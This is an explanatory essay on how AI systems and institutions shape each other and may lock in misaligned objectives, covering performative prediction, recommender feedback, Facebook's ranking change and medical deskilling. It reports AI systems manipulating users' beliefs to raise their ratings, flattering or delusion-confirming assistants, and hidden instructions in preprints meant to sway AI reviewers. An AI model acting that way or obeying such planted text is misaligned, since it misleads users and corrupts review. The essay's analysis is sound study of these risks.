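# How AI systems and social institutions shape each other, and whether this can lock in misaligned objectives

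## What is the feedback, and what would it mean for it to lock in an objective?

Most AI systems in wide use learn from records of what people have done, such as what they clicked, bought, wrote or marked as correct. People then change their behaviour because of those systems, and the next version learns from records of the changed behaviour. Schools, courts, markets and other institutions are part of the same feedback loop, since they set the rules for using an AI system and revise them after working with it for a while. The worry is that this loop might come to serve an objective that the people in it do not want, and that this might then be very hard to undo.

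Researchers call this two-way influence human-AI coevolution. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, propose it as a field of study. Their main case is the recommender, a system that suggests posts, products, routes or text. A company trains the recommender on users' choices, its suggestions influence what users choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training. Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommenders did. But they think recommenders differ because they are everywhere online, persuade better by drawing on personal data, record both the suggestion and the response, retrain quickly with little human oversight, and involve so many users and items that the results are hard to predict. The record and the quick retraining probably matter most for lock-in, because they let users' responses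 change the recommender's later suggestions much faster than readers' borrowing usually changed a librarian's advice.

They consider it an open question whether the loop makes social problems worse or milder. Shopping recommendations, for instance, may widen the range of things each customer buys while narrowing the range that all customers buy together. Only a handful of the studies they reviewed follow the whole loop. Data sets usually record people's choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

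Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, which treats people and language models as one coupled system with three variables (human cognition, data quality and model capability). In their simulation, heavier reliance on AI can tip the system into a poor state with little diversity. This shows that such a state is possible in a simple model, but not that the world is heading there. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points to a larger gap: current models struggle to include laws and norms, which evolve along with people and AI.

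### An essay grader, invented for illustration

The following case is made up, but each step in it is ordinary.

A country's national exam includes an essay paper to test how well sixteen-year-olds can argue in writing. To save money, the exam board adopts an AI grader that a contractor trained on old essays and the marks examiners gave them. In those essays, the pupils who argued well also tended to state a thesis early, number their reasons and answer one objection before the end, so at this point the grader is correct to give higher marks to essays laid out that way.

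Pupils find out that the grader rewards the layout, so they use it. Teachers teach it because parents and inspectors judge them by results. Two years later, the contractor trains a new version of the grader on recent essays. Nearly all of these essays use the layout, and most of their marks came from the old version. The board then notices that its remaining human examiners disagree with the grader about some unusual scripts. It wants consistent marks, so it rewrites the marking guide to match the grader. New examiners train on that guide and next year's teachers read it, which completes one cycle of the feedback.

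The essay grader is an *adaptive AI system*, one whose behaviour changes with new data through retraining, user feedback, memory or replacement by a new version. The OECD's definition of an AI system notes that systems vary in how much they adapt after deployment. A system can respond to its inputs without adapting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to the temperature through a rule that may never change. Similarly, a language model answers different prompts differently while its parameters stay fixed, and information from one conversation persists only if the surrounding software stores it. The essay grader does not change during an exam season, but it is adaptive because the contractor replaces it with new versions.

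Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, use a narrower definition of feedback, in which the algorithm changes without further work by engineers. This fits a news feed that updates by the minute, but it would exclude the exam, where the loop runs through a contractor and a committee. A slow loop like that can still entrench an objective, although somebody gets a chance to stop it in each cycle.

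The exam is an *institution*, meaning a lasting set of rules, roles and habits that organises what people do. Economists and philosophers define the term differently. Hodgson's *What Are Institutions?* (2006) counts any system of established and prevalent social rules, including money and table manners as well as firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* focuses on organisations and systems of organisations. It also distinguishes an institution's formal structure from its culture, the informal attitudes and norms of the people in it. In the exam, the culture changed first. Teachers had been teaching the layout for two years before anyone changed the marking guide, so an observer who read only the rules would have missed the change.

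### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

In *reinforcing feedback*, a change causes more change in the same direction. The systems analyst Donella Meadows gives flu and bank interest as examples in *Leverage Points* (1999), since more infected people infect more people and more money earns more interest. In *balancing feedback*, a change sets off a response that reduces it. Meadows's example is a thermostat with its furnace, and she says any such loop needs a goal, a way to detect departures from the goal, and a response. Engineers call the two kinds positive and negative feedback, but these terms don't mean good and bad.

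*Loop gain* is the size of a small push after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. Suppose ten extra pupils take up the layout, and through teachers and retraining this brings in twelve more in the next round. The gain is 1.2, and the rounds after that bring in about 14, 17 and 21. If instead the ten bring in only eight, the gain is 0.8, later rounds shrink, and the total comes to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 pupils. In general, a push of size *x* adds up to *x* ÷ (1 − *g*) when the gain *g* lies between 0 and 1. A small bias can therefore grow many times larger even in a loop that dies out. With a gain of 0.9, for example, ten pupils become a hundred.

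Balancing feedback lowers the gain. Some schools might drop the layout after university tutors complain that new students cannot argue, or after a newspaper gets full marks for a well-structured essay of nonsense. If that removes four of every twelve pupils the loop brings in, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the fashion for the layout fades.

Meadows observes that runaway loops are rare because a balancing loop usually limits them eventually. An epidemic ends when people take steps against infection or when no one is left to infect. The layout will stop spreading in the second way, once every pupil uses it, without anyone having corrected anything.

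Balancing feedback can also hold a bad state in place. Once the new marking guide is in force, a pupil who tries something else loses marks, the teacher speaks to them, and the pupil returns to the layout. *Appendix 1 Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), a list of terms for the study of tipping points, defines a stable state as one that balancing loops maintain by resisting change. So one has to ask which state the balancing feedback maintains, as well as whether a system contains any.

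A related idea is *hysteresis*, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. If the board withdrew the grader in year five, the layout would survive because the guide, the textbooks and the teachers' habits would still favour it. Mathematical models make it possible to state exactly when a loop behaves like this.

### Three things people call the objective

The question of what the exam is for has three true answers. The *stated goal* is to find out who can argue in writing. The contractor optimises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is agreement with the marks in the training data. The *effective objective* is what the AI system and the institution together push towards, regardless of the stated goal. After a few rounds, they push towards essays in the approved layout.

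*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a goal can change as it passes between levels of an organisation and its market. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper gives a similar example from schooling that involves no AI. Political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores, people then debate how to raise them, and the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken. Teaching to the test is much older than machine grading, but a machine grader plausibly makes it more uniform and speeds it up, since one model marks every script and its successor learns from the result.

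No document states an effective objective, so people have to infer it from behaviour. In Meadows's example, an extraterrestrial watching someone fill a bathtub would see no goal, but could work out the intended water level by watching the taps for long enough. People can infer an institution's objective in the same way, by looking at which departures set off a correction. This method also guards against treating every bad result as an objective. In 2017, as Pedreschi and colleagues recount, navigation apps sent so many drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. That was harmful, but nothing in the system was pushing towards jams, because when a street clogs up there is reason to route the next driver elsewhere. In the exam, the corrections do push towards the bad result, since an original essay draws a low mark and a talk with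 the teacher.

A *misaligned objective* is an effective objective that departs from what the people affected want, or would want on reflection. The exam has one although every part of it works as designed. The grader predicts marks accurately, pupils try to do well, teachers help them, and the board keeps its marking consistent. Edelman and colleagues warn that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. In the exam case, the objective is misaligned even though the board's goals are not bad. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the general claim that "alignment does not compose", meaning that well-behaved parts may form a badly behaved whole once they interact with institutions and incentives. The experiments support this claim less strongly than the logic does. They mostly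 concern groups of AI agents, and Großmann concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

The problem starts with the proxy, because optimising a measure can break its link with what it was meant to measure (Goodhart's law). The damage may not show at first. Großmann cites work in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved true performance and then reduced it. The same could easily happen with the exam. Pupils who had never planned an essay would gain from learning a layout, so early reviews of the grader would be favourable.

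The definition is hard to apply because, as Großmann points out, AI systems may change the values by which people judge them, which he calls *performative target shift*. After ten years of the grader, parents and teachers may sincerely think that the approved layout is what good writing looks like. Judged by what they want now, the objective would no longer be misaligned. Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned merely because things turned out badly, and recommends judging it against a target fixed in advance. That is feasible for an exam, because the board wrote down what the essay paper was for before it bought the grader, but it is much harder for a whole culture. Edelman and colleagues would distinguish value changes that people endorse after deliberation from drift under pressure or manipulation. This is the right distinction, and "on reflection" in the definition depends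 on it, but nobody has a settled way to measure it.

### How hard it is to leave

Grading lock-in by what it would take to escape is more useful than defining it by how long it lasts, as writers on the subject often do. *What Is Lock-In?*, from the group Formation Research, describes lock-in as features of the world, typically negative elements of human culture, becoming stable for long periods. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post linked to the same group, specifies centuries, millennia or longer, and calls its definition a bit vague. Lasting a long time also doesn't mean that something is hard to change, since a country may drive on the left for centuries mainly because nobody minds.

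The mildest degree of lock-in is *costly to reverse*. The exam board could drop the AI grader at any time, but it would have to recruit and train thousands of examiners and defend a year of results that nobody could compare with the previous year's. How hard it is to reverse course depends largely on *fallback capacity*, the staff, skills and procedures that would let an institution work without the AI system.

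Lock-in is *reversible only by outside intervention* when nobody inside has both the power and the reason to act. A teacher who abandons the layout harms this year's pupils, a board that abandons it admits that past grades meant little, and the contractor's business depends on continuity. Change would have to come from a legislature, a court, or universities that stop accepting the exam. An outsider must also act on the right part of the loop. Matias and Wright describe how Instagram restricted searches for material on self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, but the material's promoters adapted and gained popularity.

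*Irreversible* lock-in means that no one can restore the earlier options, however hard they try. The glossary by Abrams and colleagues also uses the word for changes that take much longer to undo than they took to happen. An exam that went wrong in two years and took ten to repair would be irreversible only in this looser sense. It is hard to make the exam irreversible in the strict sense, because a determined government could rebuild the essay paper from old scripts and guides, even though individual pupils would not get their schooling back. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similarly strict test to the loss of human influence over whole societies. They argue that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment while people keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that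 artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or more. Their claim is about what would become technically possible, and the exam example is not evidence for or against it.

### Beliefs, practices and objectives

It also matters what gets locked in. The essay loop has a place for each of three candidates, and they can come apart.

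Pupils and teachers who learn from the grader's marks could form the *belief* that an essay without numbered reasons is bad. They would meet little evidence against it, because they would seldom see such an essay earn a high mark. To show that the belief is locked in, a researcher would have to present good contrary evidence and find that the belief survives.

A *practice* could lock in if the board lets its examiners go and schools build their lessons around the grader. This doesn't depend on belief, since every teacher in the country might think the layout silly and teach it anyway. The position paper *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI lock-in" in this sense, for reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them vulnerable when the systems become unavailable. We can test whether a practice has locked in by taking the tool away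 and seeing whether people can cope.

An objective could become locked in once the new version learns from essays written for the old one and the board rewrites its guide to fit. The standard people would use to notice the error has then shifted with it. We can test for this by trying to change what the system rewards and watching whether marks, teaching and the next round of training follow the change or return to where they were.

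Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose a study found that the board could no longer mark a single script by hand. That would establish a locked-in practice, but the objective would not be locked in if the board could still retrain the grader next month to reward original argument. Conversely, the numbered layout might go out of fashion in a year, replaced by whatever the new version scores highly, while the exam went on training pupils to please the grader. Anyone tracking only the layout would report a healthy, changing system. Sienicki and Sienicki argue, about catastrophic risk, that support for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same is true of a loop as small as this one.

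## How does an AI system learn from a world it has already changed?

When the contractor in the exam example retrained its grader, it used essays that pupils had written to score well with the previous version. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that making a prediction changes the thing it is about. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out the mathematics in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then.

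Acting on a performative prediction can make it come true. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Similarly, police patrols record more crime wherever a model sends them. Acting on a prediction can also make it false, as when a navigation app predicts that a route will be fast and the drivers it sends there fill the road. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and hope that this help will make the predictions false.

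### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce when model θ is in use, and researchers call D the *distribution map*. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss, or penalty for errors, on D(θ).

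A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that θ produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce. In general, neither property implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can check stability by retraining once, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every possible model.

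A small invented case shows how the two come apart. A video site has two equally large groups of viewers. Those with x = 1 watched a cooking video last week, and those with x = −1 did not. The site predicts whether each viewer will watch one today, and it promotes cooking videos to the viewers it expects to watch them. The probability that a viewer watches is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

and the site's prediction is 1/2 + θx. Here μ is how far each group would lean from an even chance without any influence from the site, and ε is the strength of that influence. The loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

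With θ = 0, the site predicts 50% for everybody, and 60% of the first group watch. Retraining on these records sets θ to 0.1 to match them. But the new predictions change what the site promotes, so 62.5% of the first group now watch, and the next round sets θ to 0.125. Each new θ equals μ plus ε times the previous θ. The next value is 0.131, and θ settles at μ ÷ (1 − ε) = 0.133, which is the formula for a push that goes round a loop with gain ε. The site then predicts 63.3%, and 63.3% watch. The model is stable and its predictions are correct, but no one could tell from the latest records that the site itself caused a quarter of the lean.

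Suppose the site instead tries out many values of θ on live viewers and keeps the one with the smallest loss afterwards. It then minimises the performative risk, which is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². This is lowest at θ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| θ | How the site gets there | Prediction for x = 1 | Share who then watch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | Retraining once | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
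| 0.133 | Retraining repeatedly | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | Minimising loss after deployment | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The last model's predictions are off by five percentage points, but it still has the lowest loss. Squared error has two parts: the gap between the prediction and the true probability, and the unpredictability of the viewers. Overstating the difference between the groups adds 0.0025 to the first part but removes almost twice as much from the second, because stronger promotion makes viewers more predictable.

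So a system scored on its own effects can improve its score by steering people, even if no one intends it to. The improvement is tiny here, but it grows quickly with ε. When ε = 0.6, retraining still settles, reaching θ = 0.25, where three quarters of the first group watch. But the loss after deployment is lowest at θ = 0.5, the largest possible value, where the site predicts with complete certainty and 90% of the first group watch.

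*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for minimising the performative risk directly. This makes sense when the loss measures a real harm, but when it measures prediction error, the optimal model may well be worse for people than the stable one. The school districts have a version of this problem. If the model marks a pupil as unlikely to graduate and extra help gets the pupil through, the prediction counts as an error, so a district that judged its model by accuracy alone would rate it higher if the help did not work.

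### When retraining settles

Whether repeated retraining converges depends on how strongly people respond. The original result by Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities, given here in the notation of Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*:

- L, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to turn one distribution into the other if both were heaps of soil.
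- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- α, the strong convexity, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards.

Suppose two versions of a model differ by an amount d. The data they produce differ by at most Ld, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βLd, and the retrained models differ by at most βLd ÷ α. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most Lβ/α. If this ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. In the video example, L equals ε, while α and β are both 2, so the ratio is 0.25 and each step is a quarter of the one before.

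The guarantee fails at 1 or above. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which probably has no fast algorithm. This holds even with a squared-error loss and a response linear in θ.

There may be no stable model if a small change in a prediction can make people's outcomes jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that such jumps are common because institutions often act on a cutoff. For example, if a school helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. In the simplest case, the model is a single prediction, θ, and the outcome is 1 when θ is 1/2 or less and 0 when θ is higher. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining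 changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

Farina and Perdomo get around both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. Their proof covers any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, however people respond. In the jumping case, retraining on all the records so far, instead of only the latest ones, is enough, because the models then hover around 1/2. They think this helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway loops. The result is less reassuring about lock-in, because stability only means that retraining gives no reason to change the mixture, and the proof doesn't limit how far the models have changed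 people along the way.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about where retraining ends up. It assumes that outcomes contain a *stable signal*, a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The rest echoes the model's predictions and may be much larger than the stable signal. If each round of retraining also shrinks the predictions enough (regularisation) or keeps only their relative sizes (normalisation), the model's ranking of items converges on the ranking by the stable signal. Even if a click is 90% due to the site's ranking and 10% to quality, the model eventually ranks items by quality. With normalisation, the paper's bound on the remaining error falls by a tenth in each round, so cutting it to a tenth of its initial value takes about 22 rounds.

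This depends on the feedback being about equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while another has a signal of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.6. Under Hardt's formula for uneven feedback, the stable prediction is the signal divided by one minus the feedback strength, which gives 0.375 for the better video and 0.5 for the worse one. The worse video ranks higher because it responds more to promotion. The signal also has to stay in the data. In the exam, the stable signal was the examiners' independent judgement, which the board's new marking guide removed.

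Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text generated by earlier models. If a tenth of the training text in every round is new human writing, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. With no new human writing, the gap stays the same. Correction is far slower when developers keep old data, as they usually do. If they keep every batch and a tenth of each new one is new human writing, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

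*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models are already making human language more like their own. If so, even new text written by people carries some of the models' influence, and human writing is not the fixed standard assumed above.

### Systems trained on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, so a chatbot that steers people may change the judgement that produces its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. A reward function gives a number to each action an AI system might take, and most training methods treat a person's reward function as fixed. The paper adds a *cognitive state*, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines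 how the person rates the system's actions, and those actions can change the state.

In their main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob first rates this at −100, but once he is a believer he rates it at +100. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning typically maximise the ratings, or clicks, that people give at the time. If such a system plans more than two steps ahead, it does best by converting Bob, because his later ratings outweigh the first one.

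Recording what Bob wants at the start and pursuing only that can still lock in his views. If he is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences keeps him one. If he drifted back to his old views by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new ratings from time to time may not end it, since he would ask for more of the same. While he remains a believer, neither he nor the system has a reason to change anything, so only luck or outside intervention can reverse the lock-in.

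Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because people lose trust only later. If it plans further ahead, it will avoid the clickbait but can find slower ways of changing people.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose, and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows only policies that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. Such caution can rule out changes people want, including those they seek from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can fit a story about sinister influence or one about welcome influence, so the mathematics alone can't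 determine which changes are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues describe what a system would do if it optimised ratings perfectly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the first large-scale evidence from real conversations. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

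The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these. Severe cases include an assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over many decisions across different parts of life. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test on such a short scale.

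Severe potential for distortion was rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that the first rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day for an assistant that has a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential was much more common on personal subjects, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle against less than 1% in software development. Users mostly asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and seldom objected to them.

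To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that were not their own. These signs often included expressions of regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Regret works as balancing feedback, at least if the user returns to the conversation to express it. A user in Bob's position gives a thumbs up, so the developer doesn't learn that anything went wrong.

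These findings do not show that training on approval caused the disempowering conversations. Users chose whether to leave ratings, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot separate the effect of new models from changes in who uses Claude, what they discuss and who leaves ratings.

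The researchers did test the training signal more directly. Developers often use a *preference model*, which learns from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers generated up to 32 answers and selected the one that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not much change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. This is evidence against the idea that such training strongly encourages disempowerment. It also gives no sign that the training discourages it, so developers would need some other way to reduce it. User approval can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an over-flattering version of its model GPT-4o, but that doesn't show that approval explains the Claude results.

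### Tests that do not respond

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Trivedi and colleagues argue that benchmarks miss much of what matters after deployment, because people, institutions and other AI systems adapt when a system improves, while a benchmark stays the same. They call the difference between performance on past data and performance in use the *train-test-deploy gap*. They propose *dynamic evaluation*, in which a system interacts with other parties that adapt to it. No existing test meets all their requirements, which include parties that adapt strategically, as real ones would, and scores that are comparable across systems and runs.

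Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system cannot rely on predicting how everyone will adapt, because a new system creates situations without precedent in its data, people respond to being predicted, and there are too many combinations of responses to model. They add that even a perfect forecast would not give the people affected a say, which seems to be their strongest point. The other reasons are partly matters of degree, since a developer who releases a system gradually can learn from how people respond.

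Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It focuses on adaptation that makes a system perform worse, arguing that the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others' responses destroy that pattern. This fits navigation apps and loan applicants who learn to game a credit score, but the video site is a counterexample. The model with θ = 0.1 has an average loss of 0.240 on the old records, and its loss falls to 0.235 in use. A developer who compared these numbers would conclude that the launch had gone slightly better than expected. This case is probably more worrying for lock-in, because a falling loss gives nobody a reason to investigate.

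In a dissertation, Raab asks whether an initially aligned AI system stays aligned as others adapt to it. Retraining can't guarantee that, because it fits the system to people who have already changed. Trivedi and colleagues sketch a possible example in radiology. In their scenario, junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, senior doctors lose the skill of reading scans unaided, and both come to confirm the system's suggestions, which it then treats as correct answers. Its measured accuracy could stay high. To check whether it was still right, a hospital would need independent evidence, such as biopsy results or scans read by doctors who had not seen its suggestions.

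## How do institutions change around the AI systems they use?

Political parties, publishers and hospitals have already changed how they work because of AI systems. Some changes are deliberate, as when a party rewrites its posts to suit a ranking algorithm. Others may happen without the people involved noticing, as when doctors become worse at spotting polyps.

### Working to the measure

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who observed in the 1970s that measures of the money supply became unreliable once policymakers used them for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that relying on a social indicator for decisions also corrupts the activity it monitors. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, where contractors who taught struggling pupils with teaching machines earned more if test scores rose,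 and they taught the answers to the test. Both laws apply to the essay exam, where the marks stop separating good arguers from the rest (Goodhart's law) and the lessons become corrupted (Campbell's law).

Machine-learning researchers use the term *strategic classification* for cases where people change a model's inputs to get a better result from it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because patients the model classifies as "high-risk" receive extra care.

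Facebook is the best-known large-scale case. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees, to favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the change using internal documents. Under the company's points system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. According to the documents, the company was also responding to a decline in comments and original posts, which it feared would eventually lead people to leave.

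A points system like this rewards a furious argument more than quiet approval. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) suggests that political posts survived the change because controversy produces the kind of interaction the new ranking favoured. In the autumn of 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but also said "you use what works".

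The Polish figure is weak evidence. It is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, passed on by Facebook staff and then by journalists, and the documents don't name the party. A party that campaigns negatively also has a reason to blame the platform. The Washington Post (2021) found that an outside analysis of public posts only partly supported the parties' complaints. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

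Larger studies offer partial evidence. In *Are Campaigns Getting Uglier, and Who Is to Blame?*, Klinger, Koc-Michalska and Russmann (2023) coded 14,293 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries and found more negative campaigning in the 2019 European elections than in 2014. Comparing two elections can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events between them, including the 2015 migrant crisis. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) looked at 8,153 posts from the 2019 campaign and found that negative posts attracted more shares, which gave parties an incentive to publish them, yet parties still published fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones.

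*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative Facebook posts from news outlets in six countries drew less engagement than the outlets' other posts, though this varied a lot from one outlet to the next.

The best evidence that ranking by engagement can favour anger comes from Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in date order. The chosen tweets expressed more anger, by about half a standard deviation, and more hostility towards the other political side, by about a quarter of one. Users got less value from the political tweets the algorithm chose than from those in date order. The study shows that people posting on one platform had an incentive to write angrier tweets, but it doesn't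 measure how they responded. The 2018 change probably did push some parties towards attack politics, but nobody knows by how much, and the 80% figure doesn't measure the effect.

### Rewriting the rules

An organisation may also rewrite its own instructions in the system's terms, as Facebook did. The 2018 change shifted product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The interaction score, known inside the company as MSI, then became a test that later fixes had to pass. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal memo in which Zuckerberg is open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was by then using the proxy to judge corrections to it, much as the exam board rewrote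 its marking guide to match the grader.

Academic peer review is also changing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review to the first round of reviewing for its 2026 conference. People still reviewed the papers and gave the scores. Some researchers were already trying to influence AI reviewers in July 2025, when the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions to review them favourably. Conference organisers therefore have to check submissions for such instructions, which they didn't have to do a few years ago.

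In medicine, the new rules concern training. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a curriculum for using AI that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published in 2026. The obstacles the curriculum addresses include "algorithm aversion", or doctors' reluctance to rely on software. The profession now treats some resistance to AI as a problem for training to solve. A doctor who ignores a good detector may miss a cancer, and the curriculum aims for safe use as well as effective use.

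Regulators can also discourage people from relying too much on automation. After airline pilots became too dependent on autopilot, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that they use it less, so that they could still fly the aircraft when it failed.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detectors mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

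*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI-assisted detection in late 2021. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

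Other factors might explain the result. The study had no comparison clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and doctors may have hurried because of the larger caseload. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

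With the detector switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% that the doctors achieved before they had it. Either the detector did not make up for the skill they had lost, or something else about those months lowered detection whether or not AI was in use. The researchers infer from the same figures that, if AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group are no longer working at their old standard.

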